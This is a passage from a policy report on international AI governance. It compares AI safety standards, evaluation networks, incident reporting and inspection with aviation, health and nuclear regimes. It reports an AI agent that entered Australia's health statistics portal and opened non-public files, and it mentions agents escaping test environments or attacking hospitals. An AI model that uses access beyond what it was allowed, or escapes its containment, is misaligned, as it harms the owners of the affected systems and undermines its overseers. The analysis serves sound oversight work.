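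The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) cannot ground an airline, but national regulators can bar one from their airspace. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether other countries meet ICAO standards. If a country falls short, the FAA can bar its airlines from operating in the United States. China recognises foreign aircraft certificates and crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards, and the EU has a similar rule. Any government that wants its airlines to fly to these markets therefore has a commercial reason to comply.

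Low scores can improve quickly when a government makes the effort. Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that Nigeria's score rose from 70% in 2023 to 91% in April 2026. ICAO can also organise help. After it found a serious safety concern in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

Commercial aviation had four fatal accidents in 38 million flights in 2025. Trager and colleagues cite the long decline in accidents as evidence for the ICAO model, but better aircraft would have reduced accidents even without audits, and ICAO lists technology among the causes of the decline.

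### Faster amendments at sea

Governments found a faster way to amend shipping rules after the old method failed. Between 1966 and 1973, they adopted several sets of amendments to the main treaty on safety at sea. Each needed two thirds of the parties to actively accept it, and none took effect.

A new version of the treaty, agreed in 1974, reversed the default. Under its tacit-acceptance rule, a technical amendment takes effect on a fixed date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, used this procedure after the attacks of September 2001. Its members adopted a security code for ships and ports in December 2002, which was in force by July 2004.

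An AI treaty could use tacit acceptance, under which amendments take effect unless enough states object, to update a list of required tests without US Senate approval for each change. Maritime treaties weigh objections partly by shipping tonnage, so the drafters of an AI treaty would need a different measure. If they weighed objections by compute, the United States might be able to block any amendment alone. If they counted only states, a majority could change the rules over the objections of every country that builds frontier AI, and those countries would probably refuse to sign. Tacit acceptance reduces delays caused by slow ratification but doesn't resolve a state's opposition to a rule.

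### Why AI safety standards are harder to sustain

Some AI standards would be self-enforcing, much as the telegraph code was. If developers agreed on a message format for agents from different companies, a company that ignored it would cut its own agents off from the others. Safety standards are not self-enforcing, because an untested model runs on the same chips and answers the same questions as one that has passed a safety test. Testing takes time and money, so a developer may gain by skipping it.

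Audit scores from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) suggest that countries implement standards more fully when other countries rely on the results. ICAO's members average 82.5% on the airworthiness of aircraft, where other countries rely on their certificates, but only 56.1% on accident investigation, which takes money and staff and opens no new routes. The comparison is imperfect because ICAO began auditing accident investigation six years after airworthiness.

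Another difficulty is that a standard can become outdated before it takes effect. Suppose governments propose testing every model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold every two years. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 20 during the 32 months that ICAO takes. By the time the rule applied, a developer could build an equally capable model with about 5 × 10^22 FLOP and avoid the tests.

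Researchers also disagree about how to measure what a model can do. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, and a standard forbids the release of any model that "can" perform it more than half the time. One institute scores each attempt separately and reports a 10% success rate. Another gives the model ten attempts and counts the task as completed if any of them succeeds. If the attempts are independent, it reports a success rate of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The first institute would approve the model and the second would reject it, although both tested it competently. A useful standard would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools the model may use, the prompts and the scoring method. Governments would also have to agree that these choices reflected how people might misuse the model.

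### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose to give AI safety standards the commercial incentive they lack. Their model is a new International AI Organization that would certify countries, much as ICAO audits them, and leave the supervision of companies to national regulators. It would work as follows:

1. The organisation agrees on minimum standards with national regulators and companies.
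2. Each participating state writes them into law. One version would require licences for companies that train large models, for each model above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The state's regulator checks the companies. A small country without the necessary staff could ask the organisation to check them on its behalf, though only the state could impose penalties.
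4. The organisation audits the state, looking at both its laws and its ability to enforce them, and decides whether to certify it.
5. Certified states refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries. They may also refuse to sell them advanced chips.
6. In a stronger version, a state must adopt these trade restrictions to be certified at all.

The last step makes it harder for each state to leave sanctions to the others. If every member's law already contains the restrictions, they apply automatically, and a government that wants to spare an offender has to change its law and risk losing its own certificate.

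The incentive to join depends on how many large markets take part. Suppose a country's AI companies earn $6 billion a year abroad and would spend $1 billion to meet the standards. If certified states make up half of the foreign market, staying out costs the country $3 billion in lost sales, so it does better to join. If they make up only a tenth, it loses $0.6 billion and does better to refuse. In this example, certified states must make up at least a sixth of the foreign market before the country has a commercial reason to join.

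The design also protects secrets better than international inspections would. US and Chinese officials would each examine their own country's companies, so neither government would have to admit foreign inspectors to its laboratories. That removes much of the objection that Leicht and Chatham House raise about verification, but each government would have to trust its rival's regulator.

That trust is one of the weak points. A regulator might be lenient with a company that its government considers vital to national security, and an audit of the regulator's procedures might not reveal it. ICAO's experience is a warning, since states score much higher for their laws than for their surveillance.

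The trade threat is weakest against the states whose participation matters most. When the FAA bars a small country's airlines, American passengers can fly with other carriers. If the United States stayed outside an AI regime, members would have to give up products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which might hurt them more than it hurt the United States. Nvidia is also American, so threatening to withhold chips would put little pressure on the United States. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that in the stronger version, one important state's departure could trigger a cascade of others.

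Customs officers would also struggle to enforce the import ban. They can turn back an aircraft, but a downloaded model does not pass through a port, and they cannot tell by inspecting a car or a drug whether AI helped design it. Trager and colleagues concede that export controls would have to evolve to deal with software.

The proposal has other gaps. It covers only civilian AI, so a government could escape the standards by moving a project into a military programme. Setting good standards may also require knowledge that companies and governments want to keep secret. If a laboratory found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, the organisation would need to know so it could lower its threshold, but sharing this information with the organisation might reveal it to the laboratory's rivals. Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing methods the IAEA uses to handle national intelligence,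 such as restricting it to a few staff, but expect them to solve only part of the problem.

In 2023 they hoped governments could agree on the regime's structure within six months of a summit. More than three years later, governments have not created the regime.

### What ISO and IEC standards cover

Most existing AI standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Neither is an intergovernmental body in this report's sense, because their members are national standards organisations, some of which are private. Companies send many of the experts who write the standards. Both the United States and China take part.

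ISO and IEC published their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. An organisation that follows it assigns responsibility for managing AI, assesses risks, keeps records, checks the results and corrects mistakes. Independent auditors can certify that an organisation does these things. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or a customer requires it.

This is useful for a hospital or bank that wants to know whether its supplier is well run. It is much less useful for judging whether a frontier model is safe, because the standard sets no limit on dangerous capabilities and does not specify which tests a model has to pass. A company could manage its risks well by that standard and still release a model that helps people make weapons. In 2023, Ho and colleagues found early standards from ISO and IEC but little help in applying them and little oversight. Certification has improved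 since then, but it still covers how a company manages its work rather than what its models can do, which governments need to know.

### The network of AI institutes

Work on measuring capabilities has gone furthest in a group with limited membership, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which government institutes that test AI set up in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US; China is not a member.

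After a meeting in San Diego in 2025, the group dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the change reflects a longer-term emphasis on rigorous and comparable ways to evaluate AI. A narrower purpose may also be easier to sustain when governments change, since a government that dislikes AI regulation can still want accurate tests.

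The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have run three joint testing exercises. In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on public sets of questions in mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes how the teams recorded each choice they made, including how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how long an answer could be. They also ran the tests on two software platforms. The institutes wanted to see how such choices affected the results, so they began with ordinary questions that anyone could check and left dangerous capabilities for later.

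The next exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists nine of the ten members as participants, all except the United States.

In July 2025 the network moved on to testing agents. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says the institutes tested whether agents leaked sensitive information and how they behaved in fraud and cybersecurity. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because they take many steps and use tools. A harmless final answer can follow a harmful action, so testers have to examine the steps as well as the result.

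The network completed its first guidance on best practice around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarises it in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Under the guidance, outside evaluators should define what a test is for before choosing it, record the settings and scoring rules that make results comparable, and keep improving their attempts to draw out a model's abilities. It also covers logs and common errors. These are sensible rules for conducting a test, but they do not specify what result would make a model too dangerous to release.

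Basic questions remain open even among these ten members. Most methods test only the model, so Singapore's institute has examined how to test a complete product, including its tools and safeguards. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should publish their methods but withhold details that would help someone build weapons or get around safeguards. France's institute advises institutes with little time or money to start with quick tests and look deeper only where those tests show a warning sign.

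### Why a club did this work first

A universal body would have to borrow testers, and access to developers' models, from the countries already in the network. Trager and colleagues also expect aligned states to share sensitive information more readily, and Kerry and colleagues think groups of allies will cooperate most deeply on AI because it matters so much to national security. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, for example, may itself contain information that no institute would send to 193 governments.

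The institutes also needed no treaty. Their staff could agree on a method and try it the next month, and nobody was bound to keep using it if it failed. This flexibility matters while the science is unsettled, because a formal standard could lock in a bad test.

However, the club has not been much faster. It took 20 months to produce its first guidance, which is voluntary, while ICAO takes about two years to adopt a standard that its members must apply or publicly decline. The science probably accounts for most of the delay, so moving the same work to the UN would slow it down less than critics suggest, if the same experts did it.

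A universal body will be more useful once there is a method worth spreading. It could train regulators in poorer countries and audit how well they apply the method, as ICAO does for aviation. It could also let countries that had no part in designing the tests help revise them. The ITU grew from 20 European founders to nearly every state because newcomers wanted to send telegrams to the existing members.

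China has no comparable reason to adopt the network's tests, since it is not a member and its models work without them. China and the United States could still bring their methods closer through ISO and IEC, or through the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects. Open models would make progress easy to check because anyone can download them. A Chinese laboratory and a member of the network could test the same open model for the same danger and publish their settings and scores. If they reached different conclusions and could not explain why, their governments would not be ready to write a shared safety limit based on those tests.

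## Reporting incidents and communicating in a crisis

A warning that an AI agent is attacking computers in another country loses much of its value within hours, whereas a shared test method can still be useful if it arrives a year late. Whether the warning arrives in time depends as much on the company that runs the agent as on governments.

### The path of a warning

A warning between states normally passes through five steps, and someone can delay it at each one.

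| Step | Who can delay it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer | It keeps poor logs, does not review them, or cannot see how others use a model they have downloaded |
| Report to the developer's government | The company's managers and lawyers | They fear lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, or want to finish their own investigation first |
| Decision to notify | Ministries and security agencies | They disagree about how serious the incident is, or fear blame and lost trade |
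| Receipt | The government being warned | Nobody is on duty, the message goes to the wrong ministry, or leaders refuse the call during a dispute |
| Response | Agencies and companies in the warned country | They doubt the warning, lack technical details, or have no authority over the affected computers |

Setting up a communication channel does not guarantee that the other side will take a call. In February 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary, even though the two countries had agreed to set up a defence telephone link 15 years earlier.

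Deciding whether to report an incident is harder with AI than with most other hazards. If a government explains how an agent escaped its test environment, it may show a rival what the agent can do and where the laboratory's defences are weak. Reporting a reactor leak, by comparison, gives away little of military value.

### The nuclear convention after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had found radioactive particles on their shoes and Sweden had asked Moscow for an explanation.

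Government experts met at the IAEA that summer and drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in less than four weeks. States adopted it on 26 September, five months after the explosion. It needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, which it did a month later. The Soviet Union, the United States and China joined.

The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect safety in another state. The government concerned must notify the states at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and must also notify the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and send further information as it learns more. Each party also names an authority that can send and receive warnings, with a contact point that is always available.

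The convention was quick to draft partly because the duty it imposes is modest. It sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to report, and the government that had the accident judges whether it is serious enough to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its nuclear complex there was responsible, and no state ever notified the others of an accident. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so Russia could argue that it had no duty to report even if the ruthenium came from Russia.

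Outsiders can detect radiation, so after the Chernobyl accident Sweden did not need Soviet cooperation to know that something had happened. An AI agent that breaks into a computer may also leave traces, but the owner has to notice them, recognise that they came from an AI agent and work out which company was running it.

### The 24-hour rule in public health

The International Health Regulations are more exact. They bind 196 parties, almost every state, and the World Health Organization (WHO) administers them. The current version, in force since 2007, followed the SARS epidemic, which China reported to WHO about three months after the first cases.

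When health officials find an unusual outbreak, they ask four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making that assessment. Some diseases, such as smallpox, require notification in every case. WHO can also act on reports from other sources, including doctors and the press. It asks the government concerned to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply.

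The first weeks of COVID-19 tested these rules:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | WHO's office in China finds a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China to verify the report |
| 3 January | China sends WHO information on 44 cases |
| 5 January | WHO alerts all parties |
| 11 January | A research team in Shanghai publishes the virus's genetic sequence |
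| 20 January | Chinese officials confirm that the virus spreads between people |
| 23 January | WHO's emergency committee is divided, and WHO does not declare an emergency |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency, with cases in 18 countries outside China |

China took about two days instead of one to answer WHO's request, but the later delays mattered more. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus more than a week before the Shanghai team published, and governments planning their response needed to know above all whether people could infect each other. Reporting an incident therefore takes more than one message, because a government can meet the deadline for the first while holding back the facts that would let others act.

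The response was also slow. An independent panel set up at the request of WHO's members concluded in 2021 that most countries, having already received the warning, wasted February 2020 waiting to see what would happen.

WHO's members amended the regulations in June 2024. They created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", required each government to designate an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations, and set up a committee to help states comply. The amendments kept the 24-hour reporting duty and added no penalty for breaking it. Like the shipping amendments, they did not need each state's active approval. They took effect in September 2025 for every party that had not rejected them. The United States had rejected them that July.

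### Why states notify late

South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021, soon after its scientists identified it. Within days, dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa. South African officials complained that the world was punishing them for good science, and other governments could see that they too might face travel bans if they reported promptly.

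A simple calculation shows the incentive. Suppose reporting an incident costs a state *L* in lost trade. If it stays silent and outsiders find out anyway, it loses *L* plus a further *B* in blame. With *p* as the probability that they find out, reporting is the cheaper choice when:

*p* × (*L* + *B*) > *L*

If *L* is $4 billion and *B* is $1 billion, the government is better off reporting only if the chance of exposure is above 80%. If other countries reacted less harshly and *L* fell to $1 billion, the threshold would fall to 50%. These figures are hypothetical, and the formula leaves out the harm at home that foreign help might prevent, which gives governments another reason to report.

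Incidents are more likely to be exposed if non-state sources can report them. For AI, these sources could include the owners of attacked computers, cloud companies, security researchers and employees of the developer. A competitor or a hostile government might submit a false report, so the body receiving it would need to ask for verification before alerting everyone, as WHO does. The OECD keeps a public database of AI incidents drawn from news reports, which is useful for spotting patterns but cannot give early warning of anything the press has not reported.

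It is harder to keep states and companies from being punished for reporting honestly. The health regulations call on states to avoid restrictions that go further than the risk requires, but this did not prevent the bans on flights from southern Africa. Confidentiality can help more. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from US pilots. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. Pilots are also more willing to report to NASA because it cannot punish them. An AI body that received reports but had no power to fine companies could work in the same way, although companies would still worry about lawsuits and leaks.

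### 84 days in Australia

The OpenAI agent that got into Australia's health statistics portal opened non-public files there on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The available dates give a range for each delay:

| Stage | Length |
|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's discovery | 44 to 74 days |
| From OpenAI's discovery to its report to Australia | 10 to 40 days |
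| Total | 84 days |

Detection therefore took more than half of the time, whatever the exact day in August. OpenAI also took a long time to report the incident, given that it knew whose portal its agent had entered. The three later steps were hardly involved, because OpenAI went straight to the Australian government without waiting for the US government to decide whether to pass on the news.

A treaty modelled on the nuclear convention would have made little difference, because it would have obliged the US government to warn Australia once it knew of the access but would not have obliged OpenAI to tell the US government. A stronger treaty could require each party to make its developers report such access to it. If OpenAI had had 24 hours to tell the US government, which then had another 24 to tell the Australian government, Australia would have heard within two days of the discovery. That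 would have been 8 to 38 days sooner, though Australia would still have waited at least 46 days.

To shorten the first delay, governments would have to require developers to record what their agents do on outside computers and review the records promptly. The United States could require this by law without a treaty. A treaty might help if it led other states to adopt the same rule, so that American companies did not bear the cost alone.

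How such a law defines an incident also matters. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an agent that opens files it should not have seen, but harms nobody, would probably not count. Governments could use reports of such near misses to spot a problem before it becomes dangerous.

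### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China began discussing an arrangement of their own in the spring. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry said the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks on it left out chip export controls. This kept the proposal separate from the two countries' bitter dispute over those controls.

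Five days later the White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" related to AI, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The announcement did not define an incident, as *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) pointed out.

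China's foreign ministry confirmed both parts in a one-page statement that gave few details, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The statement also mentioned a separate memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. Xi spoke of keeping AI "always under human control" (AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)), while Trump stressed that the United States was ahead and would not open its technology to China.

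In his speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. He described the channel as a way for the two governments to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He did not say when it would start or how officials would handle an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) noted.

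The Shenzhen summit on 19 November did not publicly fill these gaps. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) covers Xi's remarks on AI safety but does not mention the channel. KJZZ judged that Trump's trip had mostly produced agreements to keep talking. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the two governments have left open

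Comparing the published terms with the two older arrangements shows how much remains to be settled.

| Question | Nuclear convention | Health regulations | US-China channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a warning? | A release that could affect safety across a border | Two of four criteria, or a listed disease | "SI incidents", undefined |
| How soon? | "Forthwith" | Within 24 hours of assessment | No published deadline |
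| Who receives it? | States at risk and the IAEA | WHO, which can alert other states | The other government, at an unnamed office |
| Is there a duty to warn? | Yes | Yes | None published |
| Can outsiders report? | No provision | Yes | No published provision |

Whether governments have a duty to report incidents may matter most. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The line that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 let leaders exchange written messages quickly, but neither side had to send any. It was useful in crises that both sides already knew about, such as the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. But if an out-of-control AI agent attacks another country's hospitals, that country may not know what is happening until someone tells it.

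VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports two views on which incidents would trigger the channel's use. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, named an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country as a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The choice of threshold would affect how often the two governments used the channel. An intrusion like the one in Australia, if it happened in China, would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

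Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks with AI. A government can admit to an accident but is unlikely to announce its own attack, so the victim of an accident may not believe it was unintended. A useful alert would therefore include details that the other side can check, such as the network addresses the agent used and the time it started. Triolo thought the channel would survive or fail depending on how well it protected sensitive information.

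### Neither government hears enough from its companies

Even a well-designed channel lets governments share only what they know. In the Project Syndicate commentary *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin argue that neither government currently gets the necessary information from its own developers.

No US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, they write, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing security problems, but it does not require them to report the problems to a regulator and sets no deadline. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is designing ways to report incidents but cannot impose them. The main federal testing centre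 has $15 million a year and its British counterpart has nearly $90 million, even though US developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one.

China has the opposite problem. Its government has wide authority over technology companies, and its internet regulator has recently required safety tests and protection against loss of control. But responsibility is split among several ministries, some of which lack technical staff. Many of the top experts work in private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models or internal records.

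Lee and Hedlin want the United States to make testing mandatory and to require audits by outsiders whom the company neither chooses nor pays. They propose that China's internet regulator define what companies must report and that its technical agencies develop the tests. These reforms would improve safety at home even if the other government did nothing, so neither has to wait for a treaty.

Once people download an open model, its developer sees much less of how they use it, so even a strict law requiring developers to report incidents would miss many of them. This weakens the Chinese end of the channel in particular, because several of the most capable open models are Chinese. Victims and cloud companies would have to supply more of the evidence.

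### Two states or every state

A channel between two governments suits an incident that concerns only those two. Many incidents would not.

| Incident | Warned by the US-China channel | Who else needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| A US company's agent disrupts a hospital in China | China | Countries with similar hospital systems |
| A US company's agent opens files on an Australian portal | China at most | Australia |
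| Criminals use a downloaded Chinese model against banks in Kenya and Brazil | The United States at most | Kenya, Brazil and other countries with similar banks |
| A test reveals a dangerous capability before anyone is harmed | The other frontier state, if the first chooses to tell it | Governments that could prepare defences |

Australia is a close US ally and could probably arrange its own channel, but most countries have less to offer in return. Connecting every pair of the 193 UN members would take 18,528 channels, while a central register would need 193 contact points.

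With 193 governments reading the register, some of its contents would leak, and a detailed description of how an agent broke into a portal would help attackers. The United States and China would therefore send less to the register than to each other, and send it later. They might send nothing about a dangerous capability that a rival could copy.

Public health offers a partial solution. WHO shares information with governments on a restricted website and publishes a separate bulletin for everyone else. An AI register could similarly send an urgent, detailed warning only to the countries at risk, then give all members a shorter account once the owners of affected systems had repaired them. The developer's government would still decide most of what went into the first warning.

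The UN could start a voluntary incident register without the agreement of the United States or China. A majority of the General Assembly could ask the Secretariat to open one, and any state could then file a report if an AI agent entered its computers. With such a register, Australia could have recorded the intrusion in September, and other governments could have searched their own systems for similar traces. The register would still depend on developers to explain why an agent behaved as it did, and it would need money that the Assembly has not so far given its work on AI.

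Failure would be easy to overlook, because an empty register or a silent channel could mean either that nothing had happened or that nobody was reporting. Washington and Moscow tested their line every hour to confirm it worked. The United States and China could run regular drills with an invented incident and time each step. For real incidents, a register could publish when the incident began, when the developer discovered it, and when the developer's government and the affected country each learned of it. In the Australian case, those dates would have pointed first to a problem with the company's monitoring of its own agents.

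## Inspecting and verifying AI development

A government decides what to disclose when it reports an accident, while an inspector checks whether the government's statements are true and complete. Most proposals for inspecting AI development start from the IAEA, which has inspected nuclear sites for more than sixty years.

### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons accept checks, known as safeguards, on all their nuclear material. The checks follow five steps:

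1. Declaration: the state lists its nuclear material and facilities and describes the design of each facility.
2. Accounting: operators record what they receive, ship and hold, and the state reports the totals to the IAEA.
3. Inspection: inspectors compare the records with what is on site by counting items, weighing them and taking samples.
4. Seals and cameras: between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements.
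5. Conclusion: once a year the IAEA announces what it can conclude about each state.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. It should have 550 kg left. If inspectors measure 547 kg, they have to decide whether someone took the other 3 kg or the measurements were slightly off.

Two benchmarks guide that decision. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. A *timeliness goal* is how soon the IAEA wants to detect that this amount has gone missing.

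| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The goals roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran of the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium in July 2025.

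The missing 3 kg is well below a significant quantity. But a plant that processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it with a 1% error could lose 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, without its records showing the loss. At such plants the IAEA relies heavily on cameras, seals and inspectors who are almost always present.

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains how staff decide where to look. They work out every route by which a state could obtain material for a bomb, estimate how long each would take, and focus most on the shortest routes and the most sensitive materials.

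In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field checks, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also bought more than 2,800 satellite images.

Nuclear verification costs surprisingly little. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to it in 2026, or about €57,000 per field check, including laboratories and analysis. Member states froze the agency's regular budget at its 2025 level, with no allowance for inflation, while its workload grew. The department that runs the inspections warns in *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) that improvements to its methods and equipment increasingly depend on voluntary contributions.

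### What inspectors missed in Iraq

In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared and found it all there. Meanwhile Iraq was secretly working to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same centre. The inspectors did not routinely enter those buildings because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them. The IAEA uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council imposed far more intrusive inspections.

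Iraq also tried to exploit the inspection timetable. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel and make a single bomb. It hoped to remove the fuel between two inspections, but the Gulf War stopped the programme.

The IAEA had verified that Iraq's declaration was correct but not that it was complete. In 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol so that inspectors could also check for completeness. A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines, research without nuclear material and factories that make parts for enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material.

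The protocol is voluntary. By mid-2025 it was in force in 144 states, and another 47 had safeguards agreements without it. The EU's diplomatic service, EEAS (2026), calls it "indispensable" for assurance that a state has no undeclared material. According to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the IAEA's annual statement, the agency's conclusions for 2025 show the difference the protocol makes.

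| Group | Number of states | The IAEA's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Full safeguards and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
| Full safeguards and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Full safeguards without Additional Protocol | 32 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Old exemption for states with little nuclear material | 11 | None |
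| The five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT | 5 | Safeguarded material at selected sites stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as agreed |

The IAEA gave its strongest assurance to only 75 of the roughly 190 states where it works. It does at least admit when it cannot reach a conclusion, and it warned Iran that it would be unable to reach one without reports and access (IAEA, 2026).

The NPT does not require the United States or China to accept inspections, and both have volunteered only selected sites. This is a serious problem for proposals to create an "IAEA for AI", because an AI treaty that copied this arrangement would give inspectors the weakest powers in the two states where most frontier AI is built.

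### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same rules to every member, including the United States, Russia and China. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), verified the destruction of all the stockpiles members declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023.

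Undeclared weapons have been harder to deal with. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons since joining. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state, but none ever has. An accuser risks being wrong or facing a similar demand in return.

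The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In the 1990s states negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its biodefence programme and its drug companies.

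The two conventions differ in large part because of what inspectors have to look for. Thousands of tonnes of nerve agent in shells and tanks have no civilian use, and inspectors can watch workers burn them. A biological weapons programme can use the same equipment as a vaccine plant, and its staff can destroy a culture before inspectors arrive and regrow it from a small sample. AI chips and data centres are easier to find than a culture, but a trained model is just as easy to copy and hide.

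### Why rivals seldom accept inspections

The US objection of 2001 reflects a general problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an inspection has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it makes the state easier to attack. Often no level of inspection does both, so the states keep arming even though an agreement would save each of them money.

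In Iraq after 1991, the inspectors who searched for banned weapons also learned about the regime's security forces, and US intelligence used the inspections to gather information. When the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, their targets included units that protected Saddam Hussein. A government that expects inspectors to help choose bombing targets has a reason to keep them out even if it has nothing illegal to hide.

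*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why this conflict is worse for some technologies than others. It depends on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and on how widely the technology is used in the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and seeing more exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used. Agreements are least likely when both are true. Intercontinental missiles are easy to recognise and have few other uses, so Washington and Moscow could agree to count them. AI is close to the opposite extreme, because the same chips can train a chatbot or a system for planning cyberattacks, and banks, hospitals and armies all use those chips.

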